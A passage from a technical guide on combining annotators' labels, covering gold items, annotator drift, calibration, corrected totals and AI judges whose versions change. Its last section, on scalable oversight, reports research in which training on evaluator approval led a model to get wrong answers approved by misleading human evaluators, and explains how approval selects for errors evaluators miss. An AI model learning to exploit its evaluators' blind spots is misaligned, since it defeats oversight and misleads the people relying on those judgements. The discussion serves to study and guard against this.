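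A gold standard for 20% of patients reduced these biases to at most 10 points, and with 1,000 patients they could be negligible. With a gold standard for 50% of patients, specificity had little bias whichever model the researchers fitted. Choosing the wrong model mattered much less than having no gold standard.

A 20% gold sample was probably not always enough because it sometimes contained too few items from the rare class. With 250 patients and 8% infected, a 20% sample contains about four infected people. With 1,000 patients, it contains about 16. The running example has about 25 gold items in each class, although its gold items make up only 5% of the data, a smaller share than Koukounari and colleagues tested. The percentage needed therefore depends on the size of the dataset and the balance of its classes.

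Researchers disagree about whether to model dependence when they are unsure of it. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* recommends allowing for it among similar tests, because this reduces precision only slightly. The weak supervision study of misspecified dependencies gives more reason for caution. A requester with some gold items can compare the models' predictions with the expert labels instead of relying on either recommendation.

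### Changes in the items

Harder items lower both accuracy and agreement, so their effect can look like annotator fatigue. The weights should change in either case, but a requester who confuses the two may retrain or replace people who haven't changed.

People and AI models often find the same items hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers each label 20 texts from a published study. The workers disagreed more on texts that AI models also disagreed about. The models' disagreement could therefore help a requester find items of similar difficulty on which to compare an annotator's early and late labels, without asking experts to rate how hard each item is.

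Having several annotators label the same items also helps. If one annotator's accuracy falls on items that the others still label well, the items probably aren't the cause. *Understanding the Influence of Patient Factors on Accuracy and Decision-Making*, a study of dentists, used multiple raters in this way to investigate which cases were difficult.

When everyone's accuracy falls, the requester can test annotators on gold items from the earlier period that they haven't seen. If they do as well on these as they used to, the new items are harder. The test takes annotators' time but no more of the experts' time, if the requester has held back some early gold items. With 25 old items, the test will detect only a large difference.

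A wider range of difficulty can also raise agreement without changing anyone's overall accuracy. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and annotators are 95% accurate on the easy ones and 55% accurate on the hard ones. Their overall accuracy is 75%, but any two agree on 70.5% of items, and estimating accuracy from agreement gives 82%. This is almost the same as in the example of shared drift, although nobody has copied anyone or become less accurate. Majority vote is only 78.4% accurate, because errors cluster on the hard items.

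A change in class balance can mislead in the same way. If annotators keep a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60% while the share of yes items falls from 50% to 20%, they become less accurate, as in the earlier example, and their agreement falls from 67% to 58%. They also vote yes on 50% of items instead of 65%. Annotators who start to demand stronger evidence, like the mammogram readers, would vote yes less often too, but their sensitivity would fall and their specificity would rise.

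Tracking sensitivity and specificity separately shows which explanation is right, but it requires many gold items. If a fifth of the items are yes, 25 random gold items contain about five yes items, and a sensitivity estimate of 90% has a standard error of 13 points. Getting 25 yes items would take about 125 random gold items, or fewer with the weighted sampling described earlier for rare classes.

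### Changed guidelines

New guidelines can turn correct gold labels into wrong ones. Suppose a content moderation team narrows its definition of harassment, which reverses the correct label on 10% of items. An annotator who follows the new definition with 90% accuracy now matches only 82% of the old gold labels. A colleague who never read the update still matches 90% of them, but only 82% of the colleague's labels are correct under the new definition. Scoring against the old gold labels therefore ranks the colleague above the more accurate annotator.

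If all the annotators adopt the new guidelines at once, gold accuracy falls while agreement stays the same. If only some do, agreement is lower between those who have adopted them and those who haven't (about 76% in this example) than within each group (82%).

A fall of eight points is too small to detect reliably with 25 gold items, so requesters should record which version of the guidelines applies to each vote and expert label. When the guidelines change, experts need to relabel the affected gold items. In the running example, these are about five of the 50, but experts need to recheck all 50 if they can't tell which ones are affected.

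Old votes on affected items are also out of date. If the change came halfway through the running example, about 50 earlier items would need new votes. Having annotators label some of the same items under both versions would show how much the change matters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* made a similar comparison by assigning some workers a revised codebook for one of its tasks.

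### Online feedback loops

An online system calculates labels and updates its estimates of the annotators' accuracies as votes arrive. If it scores annotators against its own final labels, it can keep confirming a wrong estimate. In the running example, the best rule in the first half is to copy A. The final labels are then A's votes, so A's score is 100%, and it stays there even after A's true accuracy falls to 55%.

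B and C match the final labels much less often in the second half, so they appear to have become much worse. The system lowers their weights and continues to copy A's labels, while 45% of the final labels are wrong.

The requester can easily prevent this loop without collecting more votes or expert labels. One way is to score each annotator only against the others' votes, as the drift models do. When B and C agree, A matches them 86% of the time in the first half and 54% in the second. Keeping probabilities instead of final labels also helps, because A then gets less than full credit for a vote that B and C contradict.

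But these changes won't stop a loop that starts when B and C make the same error, because A then loses weight for being right. Braylan and colleagues warn that combining labels can amplify a systematic bias instead of reducing it. Separate scores on gold items would show both problems, because the system's own labels cannot influence those scores.

Braylan and colleagues also provide tests for aggregation models. Some check whether a model weights workers correctly, and others check that it falls back towards majority vote when data are scarce. For an online system, a simulation in which the best annotator suddenly gets worse would be a sensible addition, because it lets the requester check whether the system recovers before using the system on real labels.

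### Annotators who recognise gold items

Annotators' accuracy on gold items reflects their accuracy on ordinary items only if they treat both the same way. Checco and colleagues showed in 2018 that workers who share information can identify gold items, because requesters reuse a small set of them for many workers. For example, if each worker labels 180 of 10,000 ordinary items and 20 of 50 gold items, two workers would have about three ordinary items and eight gold items in common, so about 70% of the items they both labeled would be gold.

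An annotator who recognises gold items can be careful with those and careless with the rest. Checking how often they agree with other annotators can expose this. Suppose an annotator is 95% accurate on gold items but 65% accurate on the others. Judging by their gold accuracy, they should agree with a partner of 75% accuracy on 72.5% of items, but they would actually agree on 57.5%. Over 200 items, that gap is more than four standard errors. Counting gold items several times, which helps against shared errors, makes this problem worse.

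Obvious attention checks are even easier to pass. Xu and Malkin note that AI models can answer typical ones, such as an instruction to select a particular option, arguably better than people can. Passing them is weak evidence that someone labels ordinary items carefully.

The safest approach is to have experts label a random sample of items after the annotators have finished them, because annotators can't recognise gold items that the requester hasn't chosen yet. But each expert label then scores only the few annotators who labelled that item. With three annotators per item, scoring 100 annotators on ten gold items each would take about 333 expert labels, compared with 50 or fewer if they share the same gold items. A compromise that needs fewer expert labels is to share gold items but replace each one after a limited number of uses.

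### Wrong expert labels

Experts' mistakes make good annotators look worse than they are, because the gold score is only the rate at which two fallible annotators agree. If an expert is right 95% of the time on yes/no items and the expert's errors are independent of the annotator's, an annotator who is 95% accurate appears to be 90.5% accurate, and one who is 75% accurate appears to be 72.5% accurate, so the score underestimates the best annotators the most. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* makes the same point about medicine. For example, researchers compare new malaria tests with the judgement of expert microscopists, whose own accuracy they usually don't know.

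Shared errors also produce a gold score below the estimate from agreement. To separate the two explanations, a second expert can review the gold items on which the first expert contradicts all the annotators. In the first half of the running example, if the expert is 95% accurate and errors are independent, such a contradiction is nine times as likely to be the expert's mistake as the annotators'. It would occur on fewer than one in 25 gold items, so the second expert would have little to review. If such contradictions are frequent and the second expert agrees with the first, the annotators probably share an error.

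The second expert should also review a random sample of the other gold items. Reviewing only the contradictions can correct the first expert's mistakes that count against the annotators, but it misses any that the annotators share. If both experts make the same mistake, finding it requires a better source of truth, such as the later measurements that confirmed the supernovae in Galaxy Zoo.

Using several experts for every gold item is more expensive. *As if sand were stone* uses a general bound to calculate that labeling a set of cases with 95% accuracy takes ten raters who are each about 81% accurate. For yes/no items with independent errors, a majority vote of five such raters would reach 95% on average. But the paper calls its figure of ten optimistic because it also assumes independent errors.

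If better gold labels are too expensive, the requester can treat the expert as another annotator, with a prior equivalent to, say, 95 right labels and five wrong ones. Several confident annotators can then outvote the expert, which helps when the expert is wrong but hurts when the annotators share an error. Even so, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. That favours treating the expert as an annotator when the experts are clearly fallible, as the ultrasound specialists were.

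### Likely causes of each pattern

The table lists likely causes for the main combinations of agreement and gold accuracy. With only 25 gold items per period, "unchanged" may mean that the change is too small to detect.

| Agreement between annotators | Accuracy on gold items | Who is affected | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | One annotator | Fatigue, carelessness or a misunderstanding |
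| Down with the others, but near 100% with the final labels | Down | One annotator | A feedback loop that favours someone who has become worse |
| Down | Unchanged or up | One annotator or all | Annotators recognise the gold items |
| Down with the others, who agree more with each other | Unchanged for this annotator, down for the others | One annotator | The others share an error |
| Down between two groups | Down for one group | Some annotators | Only some have adopted new guidelines, and the gold labels are old |
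| Down | Down | All | Harder items, a different class balance or general fatigue |
| Up | Down | All | Shared error, from misleading items or the same AI model |
| Up | Up | All | Learning, easier items or an AI model that is better than the annotators |
| Up | Unchanged | All | A wider range of difficulty, or an AI model about as accurate as the annotators |
| Unchanged | Down | All | Old gold labels after a change in guidelines, or mistakes by the expert |

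## Checking the final labels and comparing methods

Even if no individual annotator shows a problem, the combined labels may not be accurate enough. Comparing them with expert labels that were not used to produce them tests this directly.

### Held-back gold items

The requester has to hide some expert labels until the fitting is finished, then test the combined labels against them. The requester can't use gold items that went into the fit, because if EM fixes those items at their expert labels, the combined labels automatically score 100% on them.

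Suppose experts label 50 extra items, one at a random position in each block of 20, and 85% of the combined labels match. The standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 50) = 5.0 points,

so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 75% to 95%. This is enough to reveal a serious failure, but not the 1.5-point gap between majority vote and the best weights in the running example.

The score for each period matters as much as the overall score. If all the gold items used for fitting came from the start, the requester would copy A's labels throughout. Those labels would match about 24 of the 25 held-back items in the first half and 14 of 25 in the second. Someone who saw only the overall score of 38 out of 50 might think the labels were mediocre throughout, when they are excellent in the first half and barely better than guessing in the second.

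The held-back items also have to come from the data the requester wants labelled. Beskorovainyi cites a 2024 study by Montbroussous and Monziols of a model that sorts shop products into price categories. The model scored 97.4% on a test set of already labelled products, but coded only 41.4% of spending correctly on new data from discount shops.

If experts can't label extra items, the requester can divide the existing gold items into five groups, each spread over the whole period, and fit the model five times, hiding a different group each time. The requester can then test each fit on the gold items it did not use. More simply, an online system can score its label for each gold item against the expert's before using the expert's label to update the weights.

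Comparing the accuracy of two methods takes fewer expert labels than measuring the accuracy of either one, because only the items on which they disagree can show which is better. In the second half of the running example, copying A and taking a majority vote give different labels on about 144 of the 500 items. If experts label 25 of those at random, majority vote will be right on about 22. A random 25 from the whole second half would include only about seven disagreements. In the first half, the two methods disagree on 44 items, so experts could label them all and find out which method is more accurate there.

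### Calibration

Aggregation models also estimate the probability that each label is right, and requesters use these estimates to decide which items to check again. The estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels given a probability of 80% are right.

Drift can ruin calibration. If all the gold items came from the start of the running example, the model still estimates A's accuracy at 95% in the second half. When B and C both disagree with A, the model gives A's answer odds of 19 to 9, or a 68% chance of being right. Using A's real accuracy of 55%, the chance is 12%.

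| Votes in the second half | Share of items | Stated chance that A is right | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34% | 99% | 92% |
| B and C disagree with each other | 38% | 95% | 55% |
| B and C both disagree with A | 29% | 68% | 12% |

The average stated confidence is 89%, but only 55% of the labels are right. Sending the least certain items to experts would catch many of the errors in the bottom row. It would miss those in the middle row, where about 84 labels are wrong despite a stated confidence of 95%.

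To check calibration, the requester groups the held-back items by stated probability and counts how many labels in each group are right. Of 25 held-back items from the second half, about seven would fall in the bottom row. If the stated 68% were accurate, A would be right on about five of them, and the chance of its being right on at most one would be under 1%. A common summary is log-loss, the average of −ln(the probability given to the correct class) (lower is better). Confident errors raise it most, since a wrong label adds 1.1 to the sum before averaging if its stated probability was 68% and 5.1 if it was 99.4%.

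Recalibration uses gold items to make stated probabilities more realistic. One method multiplies every log-odds by the same factor and needs few gold items. Isotonic regression fits a rising step curve and needs more. The gold items must be recent, because the miscalibration doesn't appear in those from the first half.

But recalibration can't repair bad weights, because both versions keep the probabilities in the same order. In the second half, an item on which only A says yes is given a 68% chance of being yes, when the true chance is 12%. An item on which only A says no is given a 32% chance, when the true chance is 88%. An order-preserving correction can do no better than set both to 50%, which is calibrated but ignores the evidence from B and C. With ties broken at random, the labels would be about 66% accurate, compared with 76.9% if the requester re-estimated A's accuracy. It is therefore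 better to update the accuracies first and recalibrate afterwards.

### Correct labels and correct totals

Many projects need a total, such as the share of posts that are abusive, more than they need each label to be right. Accurate labels can give a bad total. If 20% of items are yes and the combined labels are 85% accurate on both classes, they will say yes on

0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 29%

of items, almost half as many again as the true share. Useless labels can also give a good total. If half the items are yes, coin flips will get the share right on average.

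Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses gold items to correct the total. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the estimate is

λ × (average combined label over all items) + average over the gold items of (expert label − λ × combined label).

When λ is 1, the estimate is the share of yes among the combined labels, minus the amount by which that share exceeds the experts' share on the gold items. Suppose that 29% of the combined labels are yes, and that on 50 held-back gold items, 15 of the combined labels and 10 of the expert labels are yes. The excess is 10 points, so the estimate is 29% − 10% = 19%. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the expert labels. Values in between help when the combined labels are informative but noisy.

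In this example, the standard error is 5.7 points with the expert labels alone, 5.3 with λ at 1, and 4.5 with the best λ (about 0.54). With the best λ, the combined labels reduce the standard error about as much as 30 extra expert labels would. If the combined labels were 95% accurate on both classes, the standard error with λ at 1 would be 3.1 points. These estimates don't correct the labels themselves, so of every 1,000 items, 290 still have a yes label, and 120 of those labels are wrong.

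The gold items must again be ones the fit did not use. If EM had fixed them at their expert labels, the measured excess would be zero and the total would stay at 29%.

### What drift does to a corrected total

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the gold items and the rest come from the same distribution, as *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out. Suppose the combined labels overstate the share of yes answers by 2 percentage points in the first half of the run and 16 in the second. If the gold items all come from the first half, the correction is 2 points and the estimate for the whole run is still 7 points too high. If they are spread at random over the run, the correction averages 9 points, so the estimate is right on average without any model of the drift.

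The total for each period needs its own correction. Subtracting 9 points from both halves would leave the share of yes 7 points too low in the first half and 7 points too high in the second, which would look like a 14-point rise.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports drift of this kind. Annotators judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the examples appeared in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers alike, so it distorted comparisons between groups less than it distorted the absolute rates.

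If the gold items differ from the rest only in their mix of item types, reweighting can help. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that earlier versions of prediction-powered inference lacked a general way to do this and proposes estimators that provide one. But reweighting by item type won't help if annotators have started to make different mistakes on the same type of item and all the gold items predate the change.

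The same correction can speed up drift detection. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combined it with a betting-style test like Li's and simulated drift by corrupting more and more labels. The combined test raised the alarm much sooner than a test that used only the gold labels. A version that treated predictions as true labels was even faster, but it raised the alarm with extremely high confidence before the tested limit had been crossed.

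### Four AI readers and 651 human labels

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used these methods to estimate how much money US foundations and charities gave to universities for research between 2020 and 2024. The data include 799,675 grants, but many share the same short description, such as "General support", so there were only 121,070 texts to label. A rule-based classifier and three language models labelled every text as research, not research or unclear. Three people independently labelled a sample of 651 texts, then discussed the 152 where they had disagreed about whether the purpose was research.

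One text could affect the total far more than thousands of others. For example, the word "Education" covered 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. All the human and machine readers labeled it as not research, but labeling it as research by mistake could have added billions to the total.

Koomullil compared ordinary Dawid-Skene with a version in which each text is either easy or hard, and every reader has a separate confusion matrix for each kind. The easy/hard version predicted held-out votes slightly better, with an average log-likelihood of −2.212 per text against −2.230, which makes the votes on a typical text about 2% more probable. But its total was above the 95% interval for the true total, while Dawid-Skene's was inside it. Koomullil used the human labels to estimate the true total at $13.5 billion, with an interval from $12.8 billion to $14.2 billion.

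| Source of the labels | Research total before correction | After correction, with λ at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based classifier | $13.0 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $12.5 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $13.7 billion | $13.4 billion |
| GPT-5 mini | $15.0 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Dawid-Skene | $14.0 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Dawid-Skene with easy and hard texts | $15.0 billion | Not reported |

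The correction brought totals that had differed by $2.5 billion to within $0.4 billion of each other. But it hardly improved on the human sample alone, and the best version narrowed the interval by only about 5%. The sample was divided into groups by how the language models had voted, so it already captured most of what the models could add. In a simulation that favoured the machine predictions, the same correction cut the variance by a factor of seven when people labelled a simple random sample instead.

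Recalibration made a larger difference. Weighted by dollars, Dawid-Skene's log-loss was 0.238. Isotonic regression on the human labels reduced it to 0.081, about the same as a model with 58 inputs (0.082). Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the only reader, combined with simple text features and calibrated on the same labels, reached 0.090, and the sample was too small to show that the 58-input model was better. An office with a few hundred expert labels may therefore do almost as well with one calibrated reader as with four.

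The language models also shared errors. All three differed from the human answer on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent.

The largest source of uncertainty was disagreement among the expert readers. The corrected total was $11.3 billion with the first reader's labels as the truth, $10.1 billion with the second's, and $14.0 billion with the third's. That range is almost three times as wide as the 95% interval, which covers only sampling error. Prediction-powered inference moves a total towards the experts' labels, so it can't show which expert was right. The 651 texts were also too few to measure change over time precisely. The corrected total grew by 34% from 2020 to 2024, with an interval from 18% to 53%, while the four machine readers' own totals grew by 24% to 31%.

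### Comparisons on time-ordered votes

NetEaseCrowd, the Chinese dataset with six million timestamped labels, is the best one available for testing whether modelling time improves the final labels. Wang and colleagues ran 11 aggregation methods on it, none of which used gold items in the results below. They fitted each method to the whole dataset, and separately to each of six skills and each short task set. They also ran a test on the last quarter of the data alone. The table shows the accuracy of majority vote and four of the other methods.

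| Method | Whole dataset | Each skill | Each task set | Last quarter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Dawid-Skene | 94.8% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| ZC (one accuracy per worker) | 95.3% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| GLAD (adds item difficulty) | 95.1% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| EBCC (adds correlated workers) | 91.1% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 97.6% |

None of the 11 methods models time, so the benchmark doesn't directly test whether time-aware models are more accurate. Fitting each task set separately is the nearest substitute, since workers finish a set within a short period. It improved the accuracy of Dawid-Skene by 0.4 percentage points and ZC by 1.4, which left them 2.5 and 4.0 points ahead of majority vote. ZC probably gained more because a short set contains little data on each worker, and ZC estimates only one number per worker, while Dawid-Skene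 estimates six for these three-choice tasks.

Differences between skills explain only part of the gain. Fitting ZC to each skill separately improved it by just 0.1 points, so either the workers or the difficulty of the items also changed from set to set. The true labels came partly from aggregation algorithms run on the same votes, with supervisors' help, so they could favour methods similar to the platform's own.

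A model trained on old votes can also be less accurate on new ones. A neural network called LAA was 97.4% accurate on the last quarter when fitted to that quarter's votes. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the first three quarters and applied it to the last without refitting, its accuracy fell to 83.1%, ten percentage points below majority vote. They suspect overfitting, though changes in the workers or tasks could have contributed.

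No later study seems to have run a time-aware aggregation model on NetEaseCrowd. In *Online label aggregation with incomplete crowd responses*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a relative improvement of at least 7.79% over the strongest competing method on three other datasets. Their method handles votes that arrive late or not at all. It generates synthetic votes that resemble earlier ones to retain what it learned from them, which could be a drawback if workers' reliability has since changed.

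Other evidence on drift comes from different tasks or from drift that the researchers created. On Mazzetto and colleagues' animal pictures, the adaptive window beat majority vote by about two points. Mou and colleagues' system chooses between a person and a classifier instead of combining votes. When they replayed the real answers of three CIFAR-10H workers, the system gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points by taking time into account. With only 200 answers per worker, the first gain could be anywhere from 1.7 to 6.0 points, and the last could be due to chance. In the simulated version of this test, a separate rule for each position in the session did about as well as the recurrent network.

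A fixed model does not always beat majority vote either. Across Yang and colleagues' 20 datasets, Dawid-Skene was not significantly more accurate than majority vote (p = 0.15). EBCC was the most accurate method on those datasets, but it scored below majority vote on the full NetEaseCrowd dataset. Rankings from one dataset are a weak guide to rankings on another, so it is worth testing the candidates on one's own held-back items.

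### Choosing a method

The main decision is whether to estimate accuracy separately for each period. Pooling two equal periods gives a more precise estimate, but it is wrong for both periods if accuracy has changed. If accuracy changes by d, separate estimates have the smaller expected squared error when each period has more than about

n = 2p(1−p) / d²

labels with known answers. For an annotator with 75% accuracy, that is about 420 labels for a change of three points, 38 for ten points and three for 40 points. Ordinary votes count for less than gold labels. At the rate for annotator B in the running example, 420 known answers are worth almost 800 items with three votes each. Small drift is therefore usually not worth modelling, while a collapse is worth modelling even with few gold items.

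The table summarises this as a rough guide. Its limits are judgements based on the examples in earlier sections, because no experiment has tested all the limits together.

| Votes per item | Gold items | Expected drift | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any number | Any | Score annotators on gold items alone, with older results discounted, and give more work to the best |
| Two | At least 50 | Small | Dawid-Skene with one accuracy per annotator, started from the gold scores |
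| Three or more | Fewer than 10 | Small | The same model with a prior if annotators have labelled 50 or more items each, otherwise majority vote |
| Three or more | About 50, spread out | Small | Dawid-Skene with the gold items fixed, and full confusion matrices only for annotators with hundreds of labels |
| Three or more | About 50, spread out | Sudden collapses | Two-state model, with smoothing if the dataset is finished |
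| Three or more | Any number | Changes between large batches | A separate fit for each batch |
| Three or more, from programs | Few | Unknown, over many thousands of items | Adaptive window, with an alarm based on gold items |

If the annotators are likely to share errors, the requester should weight them by their gold scores rather than by their agreement with each other, whichever row applies. If the requester needs only a total, they should also correct it with prediction-powered inference.

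Running majority vote alongside the chosen method takes very little extra work. Where the two give different labels, experts can check a random sample of those items from each period. If the more complicated method is not clearly more accurate, majority vote is the better choice, because it has no weights that can go out of date.

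## When the annotators judge an AI system that knows more than they do

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its evaluators cannot reliably judge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Developers train models on evaluators' judgements, so a model can learn their systematic errors.

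The problem fits the labelling model used so far. An item is an output of the AI system, such as an answer or a program, and its label is "right" or "wrong". The annotators are the evaluators, who may be people, other AI models, or people with AI assistants. Gold items are outputs that scarce experts have checked. Like Dawid and Skene, AISI assumes that a true answer exists even if nobody can see it immediately. AISI's open questions include whether pooling several raters' judgements improves training, and whether weighting raters by their confidence helps.

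*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) studied this problem with a design called sandwiching. The researchers chose tasks on which a model knew more than the participants but less than experts. Participants tried to find the right answers with the model's help, and the researchers used the experts' answers only to score the results, much like held-back gold items. People who chatted with the unreliable model did better than the model alone or unaided people.

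Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the system, and such experts become harder to find as systems improve. If a system is right 98% of the time and the experts 95% of the time, with independent errors, the expert is wrong in about 70% of their disagreements. Having a second expert review these disagreements therefore matters even more here than in ordinary labelling.

### When the judged system improves

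Evaluators can catch a smaller share of errors even if their skill stays the same, because a better system makes fewer obvious errors. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of correct outputs, and rejects 90% of outputs with obvious errors but only 30% of those with subtle errors. The table shows what happens when a newer system replaces an older one.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right | 60% | 90% |
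| Share of errors that are obvious | 75% | 25% |
| Share of errors that the evaluator rejects | 75% | 45% |
| Evaluator's accuracy | 84% | 85.5% |
| Share of rejected outputs that are in fact right | 17% | 67% |

The evaluator now misses more than half of the errors, but its overall accuracy rises slightly because more of the outputs are right. Tracking accuracy alone would hide the problem. Following this evaluator's verdicts gives worse labels than approving every output, which would be right 90% of the time.

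The log-odds rule avoids this mistake if it starts from the right class frequencies. When 90% of outputs are right, the total starts at ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 in favour of "right". A rejection subtracts only ln(0.45/0.10), or 1.50, so a single rejection isn't enough to change the label to "wrong".

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a fall of this kind in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained AI judges to pick the right answer from a pair of answers to a hard mathematics problem, using answers from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on answers from stronger, mostly newer models that solved 42–50%. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, so this result does not depend on how often the models were right.

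Some of the fall probably occurred because the answers were unfamiliar to the judges, rather than harder to judge. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did worse on the weaker models' answers in eight of the nine combinations, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Training judges on the stronger models' answers from the start raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Further training an existing judge on them also helped. Singh and colleagues tried this with only one training method, and it reduced the fall to between 0.4 and 2.9 points.

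Evaluators therefore need to be tested on new gold items whenever the system they judge changes, even if the evaluators are the same. On gold items from the older system, the evaluator in the table would still reject 75% of errors.

### Training on the evaluators' approval

In ordinary labelling, the items don't respond to the annotators. When a developer trains a system to produce outputs that evaluators approve, they do.

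Suppose three evaluators like the one above judge the newer system's outputs, and their mistakes are independent within each kind of output. They unanimously approve 73% of the right outputs, 34% of the subtle errors and 0.1% of the obvious ones. If the developer keeps only the outputs that all three approve, the share of errors falls from 10% to 3.8%, but over 99% of the remaining errors are subtle, compared with 75% before. Training that rewards approval repeats a similar selection many times, and it can also teach the system new kinds of errors that the evaluators don't notice.

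In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human approval. The training did not make the model better at reading questions or programming, but evaluators working under a time limit approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

### AI judges that change when their providers update them

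An AI model used as an evaluator can change abruptly when a new version replaces it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI peer review, reports that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. A score threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions.

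| Change of version | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would produce. Newer versions were sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient, and they did not always agree better with people.

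Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. Sunkavalli could also use 100 human-scored essays for each version to correct the average score, which reduced the 133-point drop to almost nothing. But correcting the average does not make individual scores accurate. With a pass mark of 600, one judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones.

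Some updates do damage that no correction to the scores can repair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes users who updated their judge of proposals from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced. A random selection would have replaced 70%, so the new selection may have depended mostly on how the users broke ties.

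A fall in an AI judge's scores can mean that the judged system got worse or that the judge changed. Li's *Who Drifted* separates the two by having the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. A change in the judged system can't affect those scores, so any lasting shift in them must come from the judge. The method attributes the change to the judge if scores on the fixed items trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards.

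With Li's featured settings, the method attributed a real version update to the judge in all 60 runs. Stricter instructions to the judge were a harder case, because they also lowered its scores on new outputs and could set off the main alarm first. With an allowance of 300 items, the rule still attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another.

The fixed gold items can't reveal the problem in the previous example, where the evaluator hasn't changed but the system's errors have become subtler, because the evaluator's verdicts on those items would stay the same. A requester needs the fixed set to detect changes in the evaluator and a fresh sample of gold items to measure how well the evaluator judges the current system.

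### Panels of AI judges with few human labels

Using several AI judges can reduce the effect of their individual errors, but experts can rarely label enough outputs to measure each judge's reliability precisely. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, presents a method for ratings on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. It estimates the judges' reliability from their ratings alone, as Dawid-Skene does, but with fewer unknowns.

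AGORA gives each item a hidden quality θ and each judge a reliability α. The probability that the judge gives the item a rating of k or higher is

1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − βₖ))),

where the thresholds βₖ describe how strict the judge is. If α is near zero, the judge's ratings barely depend on quality, and the method nearly ignores them. Other things being equal, a judge with twice the reliability gets about four times the weight. On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per judge (α and four thresholds), compared with 20 for a Dawid-Skene confusion matrix. AGORA also uses the correlation between different qualities of an item, because an incoherent summary, for example, is often less relevant too.

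Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten AI models and compared each method's scores with human ratings. The table shows the average rank correlation, where 1 means the method's scores give the same order as the human ratings.

| Method | Summaries: 50 items | Summaries: all 1,600 | Chat replies: 50 items | Chat replies: all 360 | Translations: 50 items | Translations: all 19,725 |
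|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, Dawid-Skene did worse than a simple average on all three tasks, because that is too few to estimate its confusion matrices. AGORA beat Dawid-Skene by 0.026 to 0.030 with 50 items, but by only 0.001 to 0.012 with all the items. For yes/no verdicts, the theory predicts that AGORA needs no fewer items than Dawid-Skene, because the two models then have the same number of unknowns.

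AGORA assumes fixed reliability and independent errors. It still beat the average in 96% of the panels that contained two models from the same family, which might share errors. This is weak evidence that AGORA works when errors are shared, because shared errors also make the average less accurate. Ahn acknowledges that the method inherits any bias shared by all the judges.

If experts have labelled some of the items, the requester can also use those labels to drop the worst judges. Yanran Li (2026) argues against this in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. Li used four benchmarks in which 38 to 174 AI judges had picked the better of two answers. Li set log-odds weights and then fitted a calibration curve using the true labels of half the items, tested the result on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

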